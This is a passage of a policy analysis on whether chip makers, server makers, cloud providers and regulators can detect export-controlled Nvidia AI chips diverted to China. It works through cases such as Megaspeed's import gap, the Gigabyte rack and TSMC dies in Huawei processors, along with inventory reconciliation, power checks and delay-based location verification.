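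The figure is much harder to defend as an estimate of all diversion. Half of one percent of the world stock is 110,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Company-1 alone bought. Nvidia sells mainly to server makers and other partners, and the diversion happens after those sales, so Nvidia can't find the missing cases in its own sales records.

Even 110,000 would be about 145 times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule begins to require a licence for data centres serving Chinese companies.

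Nvidia or a regulator could settle much of the argument over diversion rates by picking 1,000 chips at random from the sales records and trying to find each one. About five would be missing if 0.5% of chips had been diverted, and about 30 if 3% had.

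## Could chip and server makers detect diversion from their own records?

Nvidia could pick 1,000 chips at random from its sales records, but it would need other companies' records to look for them, because its own usually end with the sale to a server maker.

### From the wafer to the server

A foundry numbers its wafers, so it can count them exactly. Each wafer holds dozens of dies, which are the individual chips before packaging, and some of them don't work. Suppose 10,000 wafers hold 60 dies each and 60% of the dies pass their tests, leaving 360,000 good dies and 240,000 rejects. If someone records 6,000 working dies, 1% of the total, as rejects, those dies can leave without the records showing a shortage. Leonid Smirnov exploited the same weakness at Luch, and the remedy is also the same. Someone other than the person who recorded the rejects has to count and test them. None of the large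 known smuggling schemes worked this way, probably because buying finished servers is easier.

After packaging, each chip can have its own serial number. The server maker records which chips and boards went into which machine, so it can use serial numbers to trace any chip to its server and any server to all its chips.

| Company | What it records | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafers, good and rejected dies, the designer who ordered them | What the finished chip can do, if another company packages it |
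| Packager | Dies received, chips finished, test results | Who will use the chips |
| Designer | Chips sold to each partner, some warranty claims | Who has the servers, unless the partner reports it |
| Server maker | Serial numbers of servers and parts, the buyer, the delivery address, repairs | Whether the buyer still has the server |

Chip and server makers' records work well for detecting theft from their own warehouses, because the makers can check the records against a count of the stock. After a sale, the records show only where the goods were delivered, not where they are now.

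Warranty claims and support requests are the exception, since the maker can learn from them about a machine after delivery. If a buyer in Malaysia owns a server and somebody in Shanghai asks for a replacement part, the maker has reason to ask questions. But a smuggler's customer would avoid contacting the maker. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month.

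A lack of repair claims could be more informative. Suppose 5% of servers need a repair each year. A buyer with 2,000 servers should make about 100 claims, and would be very unlikely to go a year without any by chance. A buyer with 20 servers has a 36% chance of making none. Large data centres sometimes do their own repairs, so a lack of claims doesn't prove diversion, and a careful diverter could avoid suspicion by bringing broken parts back from China and claiming for them. Still, a server maker could search its records for buyers with no claims at almost no cost, and the results could help decide which buyers to visit.

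### The Gigabyte rack

On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had installed a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The rack came from Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Three days later Gigabyte announced that it had matched the serial numbers to equipment it shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 (The Straits Times, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*). The company did not name the customer and said it didn't know how the rack had got to Shanghai.

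Gigabyte succeeded at tracing, which starts with an item that someone has already found and works back through the records to its last known holder. Detecting means noticing that an item is missing before anyone has found it. The trace took Gigabyte at most three days, but its records had shown no sign of a problem in roughly a year, because the delivery to Malaysia was real and the company's own stock had no shortage.

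Bloomberg found the serial numbers in Chinese financing documents, a second record that Gigabyte didn't have. Reuters separately found Chinese central bank records listing up to $270 million of AI equipment, much of it at the same data centre, that companies linked to the businesswoman Alice Huang had used to raise money. A borrower has a good reason to give a lender an accurate list of the machines that secure a loan, even if it would hide them from an American inspector. A dishonest borrower might list machines it doesn't have, but it would still need to get genuine serial numbers from somewhere. Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed, the Singapore company Huang formerly controlled, had diverted the rack. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

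Gigabyte may have missed a hint of diversion. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* describes the rack as a sample unit, which Gigabyte followed with smaller deliveries to the same customer. After trying a 72-chip rack, a customer might be expected to order more racks, or to return it or complain if dissatisfied. A maker could reasonably follow up when a sample this valuable leads to none of these, though it would mostly find customers who had changed their plans.

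A more general warning came in April 2024, when Reuters found that Chinese organisations had obtained restricted chips in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro through local resellers. Gigabyte said at the time that it complied with Taiwanese law. In 2026 it pointed to its export permits, the customer's written promise not to divert the rack, and its ban on renting computing power to Chinese-backed companies. All of these depend on the customer's promises or on officials' approval before delivery, and none required anyone to look at the rack afterwards.

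Jensen Huang had argued that such a rack would be difficult to smuggle because of its size and weight, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*. Size and weight may deter someone smuggling hardware in a suitcase, but they are less of an obstacle for a freight company that already moves servers by the pallet.

Malaysia's trade minister responded by urging Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its records of customer checks. The request makes sense, because Malaysia has no specific law against re-exporting the chips and can't monitor buyers it doesn't know about. But Nvidia's list might show only that the chips went to Gigabyte in Taiwan, so the minister would need the server makers' lists as well.

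### Promises, visits and spot checks

Written promises from buyers make a lie easier to prosecute, even though they don't reveal where a server is. Singapore's case over Aperia depends on what the buyers allegedly told their suppliers about the end user, and it would be much weaker if the suppliers had never asked.

To check whether a customer's promise is true, a chip or server maker has to visit. In December 2024 The Information, a technology publication, reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia how its chips were still reaching China, and that Nvidia had then asked Dell and Super Micro to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. People involved in smuggling told the publication that they had got past such checks, in one case by giving other machines the serial numbers of servers they had resold.

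In the Super Micro case, the largest burst of alleged diversion for which dates are given came in April and May 2025, months after Nvidia's request. This suggests that a determined buyer could prepare for the spot checks, though they may have deterred smaller buyers. Copied numbers in 2024, and the dummies that prosecutors describe in 2025, would have fooled a visitor who only read labels.

When the 2024 report appeared, Nvidia said it insisted that customers and partners follow export controls, and that unauthorised resale was a burden on its business. Dell said it would act against partners who broke the rules and could end the relationship. Super Micro said it investigated unauthorised exports by customers and took action against them.

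Nvidia's claim is plausible when chips are scarce, because if it turns away a suspicious buyer, it can sell the same chips to someone else and lose very little. This is less true of a server maker competing with others for the order, and not true at all of a salesperson whose bonus depends on it. On an order for 500 servers at $300,000 each, a server maker earning 10% would make $15 million in profit. Sending two engineers to look at the site might cost $10,000, but if they found it empty, the maker would lose that profit. The cost of a visit is therefore a poor reason to skip it, but the maker has a strong incentive to hope the engineers find no problem.

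Some employees do their checks regardless of incentives. The Super Micro and Taiwanese indictments both describe such staff, and colleagues who allegedly got round their checks. A seller could guard against this by having someone outside the sales department choose and pay the inspectors, and by letting only independent directors lift a hold on shipments.

Makers also have reasons to look harder for diversion. Gigabyte's shares fell by nearly 6% on the morning of its announcement, and a company that ignores warning signs can be liable under American export law. But looking can be awkward for a seller, since a visit may turn a vague doubt into knowledge that obliges it to stop selling. The November 2026 rule reduces the advantage of not asking, because sellers must now treat a data centre's refusal to provide enough information about its customer checks as a warning sign and resolve it.

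### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

A false customer can appear much earlier in the supply chain. In October 2024 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced chips in 2020. Reuters reported that TSMC alerted the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

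Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later put the number of dies at more than two million. If each became a working processor with a third of an H100's computing power, together they would equal about 670,000 H100s, which is close to Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The dies seem to have been diverted through a single gap at the foundry.

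As with Gigabyte, TSMC could trace the item once an outsider had found it, but its stock records had shown no sign of diversion. TSMC had made the dies, shipped them to a customer and received payment, so even a perfect count of its wafers would have balanced.

TSMC had one kind of evidence that a server maker lacks. It had made Huawei's earlier AI processor, so it might have recognised a closely related design. It is less clear how far a foundry can use such evidence. In the January 2025 rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explains that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that even when they allow it, a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product. A customer could order a die that looked too small to need a licence and have a packager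 build it into a product that needed one.

Until then, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It had since concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limit. A foundry asked to make a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors had little information beyond what the customer told it.

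The January 2025 rule reversed the presumption. A logic chip made with roughly the 16-nanometre generation of technology or anything newer now counts as a restricted data centre chip unless the foundry or packager can show otherwise. There were three main ways to do so:

- BIS has approved the designer, or the designer meets the conditions to count as "authorised".
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
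- A packager on BIS's approved list confirms the same thing.

The rule is an improvement because a foundry knows which manufacturing technology it used and can get the transistor count from the packager, without relying on the customer's description. If the rule had been in force earlier, a Chinese designer such as Sophgo could not have taken unpackaged dies merely by saying they were for something harmless.

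The rule still depends on knowing who the designer is. To count as authorised, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, have no parent in China, and give the foundry information about itself. A front company with a concealed Chinese owner might claim to meet those conditions. BIS has also extended designers' deadline to apply for approval to 31 December 2026. But the November rule barred designers based or owned in China, many other restricted countries and the five new diversion-risk countries from using the two packaging routes (National Law Review, 2026). These designers generally need to be approved or authorised. Even Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, so they need BIS's approval to avoid disruption, according to Holland & Knight.

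Foundries must report every quarter how many restricted chips they sold to each authorised designer, but they can leave out designers that are also on the approved list. The reports therefore concentrate on newer and less familiar customers, which is sensible for finding another case like Sophgo but does not give a complete account of AI chips. A complete account would require someone to compare the foundry's dies with the packager's receipts and the designer's sales, including those of the biggest designers.

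### The monthly reports under section 743.10

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added a second set of reports, from a point in the supply chain much closer to the final buyer. Sellers must file them to use the exemption for customers in Malaysia, Singapore and the other three diversion-risk countries whose headquarters or parent company is in the US.

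The duty to report falls on whoever exports the chips, re-exports them from another country or transfers them within one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The report is due on the first business day of the following month. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists its contents:

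- each party to the transaction, its role, and the parent companies of the recipient and end user;
- the final destination, and any end user other than the recipient;
- the product's export classification, name and stock code, its total processing performance, and the quantity;
- the date of each export, re-export or transfer.

Neither that list nor National Law Review's includes serial numbers or a later count of the stock. A product's stock code can't replace a serial number because every server of the same model shares it. If the lists are complete, BIS will learn, for example, that 500 servers of a certain type went to a certain company in Malaysia, but not which individual servers they were.

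There is precedent for requiring serial numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Special Reporting and Notification* rules, as they stood in March 2026, required exporters to list them when sending high-performance computers to certain countries, and even for some sales of thermal cameras to friendly countries if the seller shipped more than 100 without an individual licence. A server maker already has the numbers, so adding them to its monthly report should take little work. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 2027 and could still ask for them.

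Which sales the reports cover also limits what they can find. They cover sales to American-owned recipients in five countries, who are probably among the less risky buyers there. Other buyers in those countries generally need a licence, so BIS should see their purchases through the applications. The reports leave out sales within the United States, where Alan Hao Hsu bought his chips. If a shell company like Hsu's opened a site in Malaysia, its headquarters might qualify it for the exemption, and the monthly report would be useful only if someone at BIS checked whether the company had any real business.

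### A record of transfers without a count

If every company reported every transfer to BIS, BIS could calculate each buyer's book inventory, but it would have no physical inventory to compare it with. A buyer who received 1,000 servers and secretly sold 400 would still have a book inventory of 1,000.

Such a record could still expose some false claims. If a company reports passing on 600 servers after receiving only 500, then either a report is missing or 100 servers came from somewhere else. An analyst could also compare each buyer's server total with its electricity supply. An eight-chip AI server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them need around 10 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer's data centre has a 3-megawatt connection, at least 700 servers must be switched off or located elsewhere. The connection figure should come from the electricity company, because a buyer could forge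 a power contract.

BIS could learn more from serial numbers than from quantities alone. Say two companies in Malaysia each receive 500 identical servers, and 50 turn up in Shanghai. Reports of quantities would leave BIS with two suspects, but with serial numbers it could identify which company had received the 50 servers within minutes, without waiting for the maker to search its files. BIS could also spot the same serial number in two places, for example if a server reported to be in Malaysia had the same number as one needing repair in Indonesia. Serial numbers might also deter some resellers, who would know that any machine an investigator found could be traced to them. The deterrent effect would depend on how often diverted machines are found, which is probably not very often for servers inside Chinese data centres.

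Reconciling the records would not by itself have caught the alleged Super Micro scheme. They would have shown the buyer, Company-1, still holding thousands of servers it had bought, which is what it allegedly wanted its auditors to believe.

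## Could cloud providers' inventories reveal missing chips?

BIS can't get a physical count of chips from sales reports, but a cloud provider can easily do one. Its servers are switched on and connected to a network, so its staff can take a rough inventory remotely every few minutes.

Cloud providers can compare five kinds of records. Purchase records list the servers the provider should have. Barcoded asset tags link each server to a place in a rack. Management software reads the serial number of every connected machine and can also read those of its AI chips, so staff can notice a server has seven chips instead of eight without opening the case. Power meters show roughly how much equipment is running, and bills show how much computing capacity customers bought.

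Suppose a provider has bought 1,000 servers and 960 respond over the network. Staff find another 25 boxed in a storeroom, and a repair firm confirms that it has ten. The remaining five are missing, and the provider knows their serial numbers and when each one last responded.

An honest cloud provider's inventory works well for detecting theft by its own employees. A stolen server stops responding immediately, and the customer who was using it will probably complain. Servers also often stop responding because they have broken down, so someone has to check the rack in person. Theft is harder to detect in the storeroom, where boxed machines can't respond, and in the scrap pile, because an employee can record a working chip as failed and sell it. Comparing the scrap records with the manufacturer's list of returned parts would expose some of those sales.

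### When the provider is the diverter

The same records are worth much less if the provider's own managers are selling the chips.

| Record | How a dishonest provider could falsify it | Who outside has a version |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Leave out a delivery | The seller and customs |
| Asset tags | Stick them on dummies | Nobody |
| Machines answering on the network | Program other machines to give copied serial numbers | Customers, for the machines they rent |
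| Power drawn | Run other equipment | The landlord and the electricity company |
| Capacity sold | Invent customers | Real customers and banks |

An outside inspector should therefore start from the last column. The provider's records are weak evidence on their own, but they are still useful because false records would have to agree with all the outside ones.

Even an accurate count can soon be out of date. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes smugglers removing chips from servers after an inspection. It also mentions an accusation that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward.

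### Reconciling Megaspeed's imports

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company from the Gigabyte case, is the best public example. It rents out Nvidia chips at sites in Malaysia and Indonesia. Bloomberg found in the two countries' customs records that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) adds that the company had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. This mismatch was a good reason to visit, but it isn't evidence of diversion, since customers may have paid in advance.

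Nvidia did visit. Its staff went to 12 data centres, owned by eight companies in three countries, and Nvidia sent the results to BIS. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, which carries Bloomberg's report, says that Nvidia's figure for chips sold to Megaspeed through server makers was 50,000 lower than the trade records. The reconciliation is then:

136,000 imported − about 86,000 in Nvidia's tally = 50,000 unaccounted for, or 37%

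The 86,000 figure is only inferred from the other two numbers, and it may not be a physical inventory. Bloomberg describes it as a tally of sales, so some of the gap may be between two sets of sales records rather than between the records and the chips in the racks.

The counts of chips installed in racks are more worrying. More than half of the imported chips, or at least 68,000, were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, but Cryptopolitan reports that Nvidia's visitors saw only a few thousand of those in the data centres. About 17,500 of them arrived in November 2025, probably after the visits. That leaves roughly 45,000 Blackwell chips that had arrived earlier and were somewhere else.

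The import total is uncertain too. Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Megaspeed's network moved about 240,000 chips. That estimate may cover more companies or a longer period, so it can't simply replace the 136,000.

There are several innocent explanations for the gap, and a record that would test each one.

| Explanation | Why it is plausible | What would test it |
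|---|---|---|
| Late arrivals | 17,544 chips arrived in the month that Nvidia declared everything in order | Delivery dates, compared with the date of Nvidia's tally |
| Transit | A chip that went from Malaysia to Indonesia could appear in both countries' import data | Malaysian export permits and Indonesian import entries, matched by serial number |
| Storage | Megaspeed bought most of its chips in a rush before a deadline | Warehouse contracts, and a count with the boxes open |
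| Unvisited sites | Megaspeed rents space from several landlords | Leases that the landlords confirm, and electricity bills |
| Errors in the trade data | A clerk may count racks, boards or chips | Server makers' invoices with serial numbers |

Counting the wrong part can put an inventory off by a factor of two, since a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips holds 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. If Bloomberg compared Nvidia's tally with the full import total, late arrivals could account for about 17,500 of the missing 50,000 chips, leaving about 32,500 to explain.

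When Bloomberg pressed Nvidia about the gap in December 2025, the company replied that it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses. It would not say how many chips the warehouses held. The explanation is plausible because Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when an American permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. (The Trump administration later scrapped it.) A company that bought two years' worth of chips in six weeks could easily run out of racks to put them in.

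But leaving this many chips in storage is expensive. At the average import price, 50,000 chips cost about $1.7 billion. If they stay useful for five years, leaving them in boxes wastes nearly $1 million a day. Megaspeed also imported those 17,544 chips in November 2025, when, according to Nvidia, it already had a large stock in warehouses. It may have wanted the newest model for a particular customer, but a company short of rack space would not normally rush to buy more.

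Nvidia's tally of 86,000 may also be too high. Two of the eight data centre operators on its list told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. They may have had some without knowing it, for example if Megaspeed was renting through another tenant. But if they were right, the tally may include chips that weren't at those sites, in which case the true gap is larger than 50,000.

There may also be a large unvisited site, though that would not necessarily be an innocent explanation. In a 2024 presentation to investors, Megaspeed described a big cluster of Nvidia chips in an unnamed "specific area". Bloomberg found that the presentation used pictures of the Shanghai data centre where the Gigabyte rack later turned up, but has no evidence that Megaspeed sent chips there.

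With a list of serial numbers, an inspector could settle most of this by checking a small sample. If 37% of the 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see seven chosen at random from the server makers' lists would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. About 400 checks would measure the missing share to within five percentage points. To prevent borrowing, the inspector would have to give the numbers at short notice and visit all three countries at about the same time.

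### What the companies and governments say

Megaspeed has consistently denied diverting chips. It says that it complies with American export controls and that a Singapore investigation into the alleged diversion ended in 2026 with no action against it.

Nvidia's account has changed. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the chips were where they should be. By mid-December it said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them. In 2026 it told The Wall Street Journal that it had banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). That is hard to reconcile with the November imports, or with Nvidia's statement that same month that it had asked the US government whether to cut Megaspeed off and been told no. The ban may have stopped Nvidia's own sales while server makers went on delivering machines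 already in stock or on order.

Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive on 23 November 2026, after he had resigned over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. When he testified to the Senate on 3 December, senators asked about an interview in which he had said there was "no diversion". Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* quotes his answer that, based on its investigations at the time, Nvidia "did not believe" Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. This answer describes what Nvidia believed in 2025, so it doesn't settle where the chips are now.

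The US government hasn't said that any chips are missing. BIS opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and did an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singapore police the next month, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). The Justice Department now leads the case and has announced no charges. On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so sellers need a licence to supply them and will probably not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that diversion occurred.

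Malaysia's statements are harder to follow. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The next day his ministry said it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that the ministry also said it "has never cleared" either company and that its visits to data centres were routine monitoring.

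Singapore's police are investigating whether servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia then continued to another destination. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it got "limited information or assistance". Together, the three governments could probably obtain the sellers' lists, the customs entries and access to the buildings, but none has published a reconciliation.

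On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the company did not say how many chips it owns or which models. No results were public by early December.

The census's usefulness will depend on the list it is checked against. If the lawyers compare what Megaspeed shows them with Megaspeed's own asset register, both sides of the comparison will come from Megaspeed. A useful census would start from the server makers' serial numbers, cover the warehouses and data centres together, and have the machines switched on. It should also report the total. A law firm's findings for a client are usually confidential, so Megaspeed could publish a good result and withhold a bad one.

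### Checking power and floor space

Electricity supply is an independent check on these numbers. At about 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would need around 170 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the missing 50,000 would need about 63. If the electricity companies and landlords found that they supplied 100 megawatts in total to Megaspeed's known sites, Megaspeed could not be running all its chips there at full load.

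A cloud provider that uses too little power to be running all the chips it reports could still have the rest in a warehouse, where they would use no power. Power data can therefore test a claim that chips are running but not a claim that they are in storage.

Floor space is an even weaker test of whether chips are in storage. The 50,000 chips would fit in about 700 of the 72-chip racks, which weigh around 1.5 tonnes each. An ordinary warehouse could hold the racks. Data centre space is much scarcer because each rack needs power and cooling.

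Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) describes the buyer in the Super Micro case as a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort. The same arithmetic gives reason to question this buyer. If its servers cost $300,000 each, $2.5 billion bought about 8,300 of them, which would need 83 megawatts, or around 100 with cooling. If the buyer had really been installing the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks, it would have needed another 17 megawatts of supply in that time.

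A buyer can reply that it is growing and has to order servers before the building is ready. Many honest buyers do this, particularly when chips are scarce. But the electricity company will know when the new connection is due to open, and the seller can check on that date whether the servers are running.

Power readings are much less useful for counting chips. Suppose a server draws 10 kilowatts when busy and 4 when nearly idle. A reading of 7 megawatts could then come from 700 busy servers, 1,750 nearly idle ones, any number in between, or other equipment entirely. An inspector could narrow the range by asking the provider to run every server at full load for an hour while someone watches the meter, though this would interrupt service for customers.

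### Malaysia's planned disclosures

Malaysia plans a law that would make data centres disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use, Johari said on 12 November 2026. Of the 117 data centre projects the country has approved, 55 are operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The requirement will cover only chips under US export controls. The government expects to put the bill before parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

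Malaysian customs should already have part of this information. Malaysia doesn't require a permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required one to re-export high-performance American AI chips. Subtracting permitted re-exports from imports gives a book inventory for each company, but as with the sales reports to BIS, someone still has to count the chips to verify it.

On 18 November, Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and needed to see the shipping manifests before it could act, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. But a smuggler's manifest probably describes the cargo as something else, as Alan Hao Hsu's shipping papers did. Counting the chips in data centres doesn't depend on the manifest. On 12 November, Johari had said that some tenants had rented data centre space, imported chips and later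 re-exported them, which seems a good reason to start counting.

The minister didn't say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* says using electricity to look for smuggling has some merit but also flaws, and calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone. That is right for an exact count, but a large mismatch could still help officials decide which sites to visit.

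Under another part of the plan, operators will have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use, so one that reserves 100 megawatts and draws 50 will pay for all 100. The charge is meant to stop companies from hoarding power, but it may also deter diversion by making it more expensive to keep an empty data centre as cover for chips that have gone elsewhere.

### When every chip is present

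A provider can break the November 2026 rule without moving a single chip. Until then, American rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in other countries, and Megaspeed leased capacity to Alibaba at many of its sites. This is a point in Megaspeed's favour, because it had a legal way to sell computing power to Chinese customers and so had less need to smuggle. (It is not a strong point, given how much more the chips fetch inside China.)

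The rule's threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, is low for a cloud provider. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Blackwell chips score at least twice as high as H100s, and five 72-chip racks of them are enough to reach the threshold. Before the rule, Nvidia had told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Vanguard USA. For a provider adding 10,000 H100s, that limit would be 4,900 chips, more than six times the threshold.

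Data centres that already provide this much computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days from 19 November, until about mid-February 2027, to get a licence. They have to know who their customers are to tell whether they need one, and BIS expects their suppliers to keep records of how they check. A Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore and log in from an address there, so the contract and login records are not enough. The provider also needs to find out who owns the customer and who pays the bill.

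Many data centres can't easily do this because they are landlords that supply the building, power and cooling while a tenant brings the servers and rents them out. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that such landlords may know little about the final users and that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Malaysia's trade ministry doesn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers.

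Inventory data can help a little by showing how much computing the provider had to sell. Suppose a provider has 2,000 chips, which can supply 1.44 million chip-hours over 30 days. If it bills customers for 1 million chip-hours and the machines' logs show 200,000 idle, then somebody used the other 240,000 without being billed, equivalent to 333 chips running all month. An inspector would want to know who used them. But the chip-hours will still balance if a Chinese customer uses the chips under another company's name and pays for them.

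The contracts may be more revealing, because they can give investigators a customer and a number of systems to compare with the racks. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* (2026) reports that Reuters obtained 110 documents from 2024 and 2025 covering $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems, linked to Apex Enterprise Solutions, which the article describes as an Alibaba subsidiary. The documents don't show that anyone shipped the systems to China or that Chinese companies used them remotely, and Alibaba disputes the allegations about Apex.

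Ownership could be a problem even if the law firm finds all of Megaspeed's chips. American investigators have also been looking into whether the company, which is registered in Singapore, is really Chinese, and C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's parent was in China when Megaspeed bought the chips, the sales needed a licence wherever the chips are now.

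## Can remote location checks replace a physical count?

A cloud provider's network can list its chips every few minutes, but an outsider reading that list has to trust the provider's software. To avoid relying on it, a trusted server can send a chip a signal and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. This check could replace most routine counting of chips that are switched on and connected. It can't locate chips that don't reply, which are likely to include smuggled ones.

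### Timing a chip's reply

The method, called delay-based or ping-based location verification, adds a clock to the cryptographic identity check that an inspector could do in person:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
3. The server stops the clock when the signature arrives and checks that it is genuine.
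4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 km of distance. If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur after 6 milliseconds, it is within 600 km. It can't be in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 km away and a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. (Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through glass, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 km per millisecond.)

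Congestion, indirect routes and the time the chip takes to sign its reply all make it seem further away than it is. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, but some delay always remains. A reply after 25 milliseconds might come from Guangzhou or from a nearby data centre with a poor connection. A slow reply therefore can't prove that a chip is in China, although a quick one can prove that it is elsewhere.

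*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that timing a chip's replies can locate it to within 10 to 1,000 km. GPS is far more precise, but its signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre, and someone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. A precision of several hundred kilometres is enough to show that a chip in Malaysia is not in China. This is harder to show for a chip in Hanoi, which is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. Any reply there that takes longer than 1.4 milliseconds is inconclusive, and signing the reply could take that long by itself.

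### What a quick reply proves

A quick reply proves that the chip's secret key was within a certain distance of the server at that moment. It doesn't show which building the chip is in or who is using it. A buyer could move chips from the declared data centre to another in Malaysia, or rent them to a customer the rules forbid, and the chips would still pass the check.

The proof also assumes that the key is still inside the original chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract it. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests. This is promising, but telling millions of chips apart would be much harder.

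IAPS accepts that moderately or highly capable adversaries could manipulate delay-based checks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* makes the usual reply that the checks are a cheap deterrent and work best against large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. The point about large data centres is convincing if each chip has to be compromised separately, but not if one software flaw would let a smuggler fake every chip's location at once.

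### Chips that don't reply

Repeated location checks amount to a continuous inventory. The book inventory is the list of chips sold, and the physical inventory is the list of chips that replied from an acceptable distance. The difference between the two lists is the chips that did not reply or replied too slowly.

Chips often fail to respond to a location check because they have broken down, are still in boxes, or are on a network with no outside connection. A smuggler can also keep a diverted chip off the internet so that it never sends a reply showing it is in Shanghai, for example. The missing reply will then be the only sign that the chip has gone.

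Suppose a fleet has 100,000 chips, and 2% of honest owners' chips are silent in any month. If someone diverts 500 chips and all of them go silent, the verifier would expect 1,990 of the other 99,500 to be silent too, for a total of 2,490, or about 2.5% of the fleet.

Chips go silent together when a data centre loses power or an operator changes a firewall, which makes the ordinary total vary more. If chips went silent independently, that total would rarely vary by more than 100, and the extra 500 would stand out. If its standard deviation is 300, an alarm with a 5% false alarm rate would have only about a 50% chance of catching the loss. Someone who took 50 chips a month would be even harder to notice. Watching only the total gives up the main advantage of item accounting and leaves the verifier with the same kind of measurement error that plutonium plants face.

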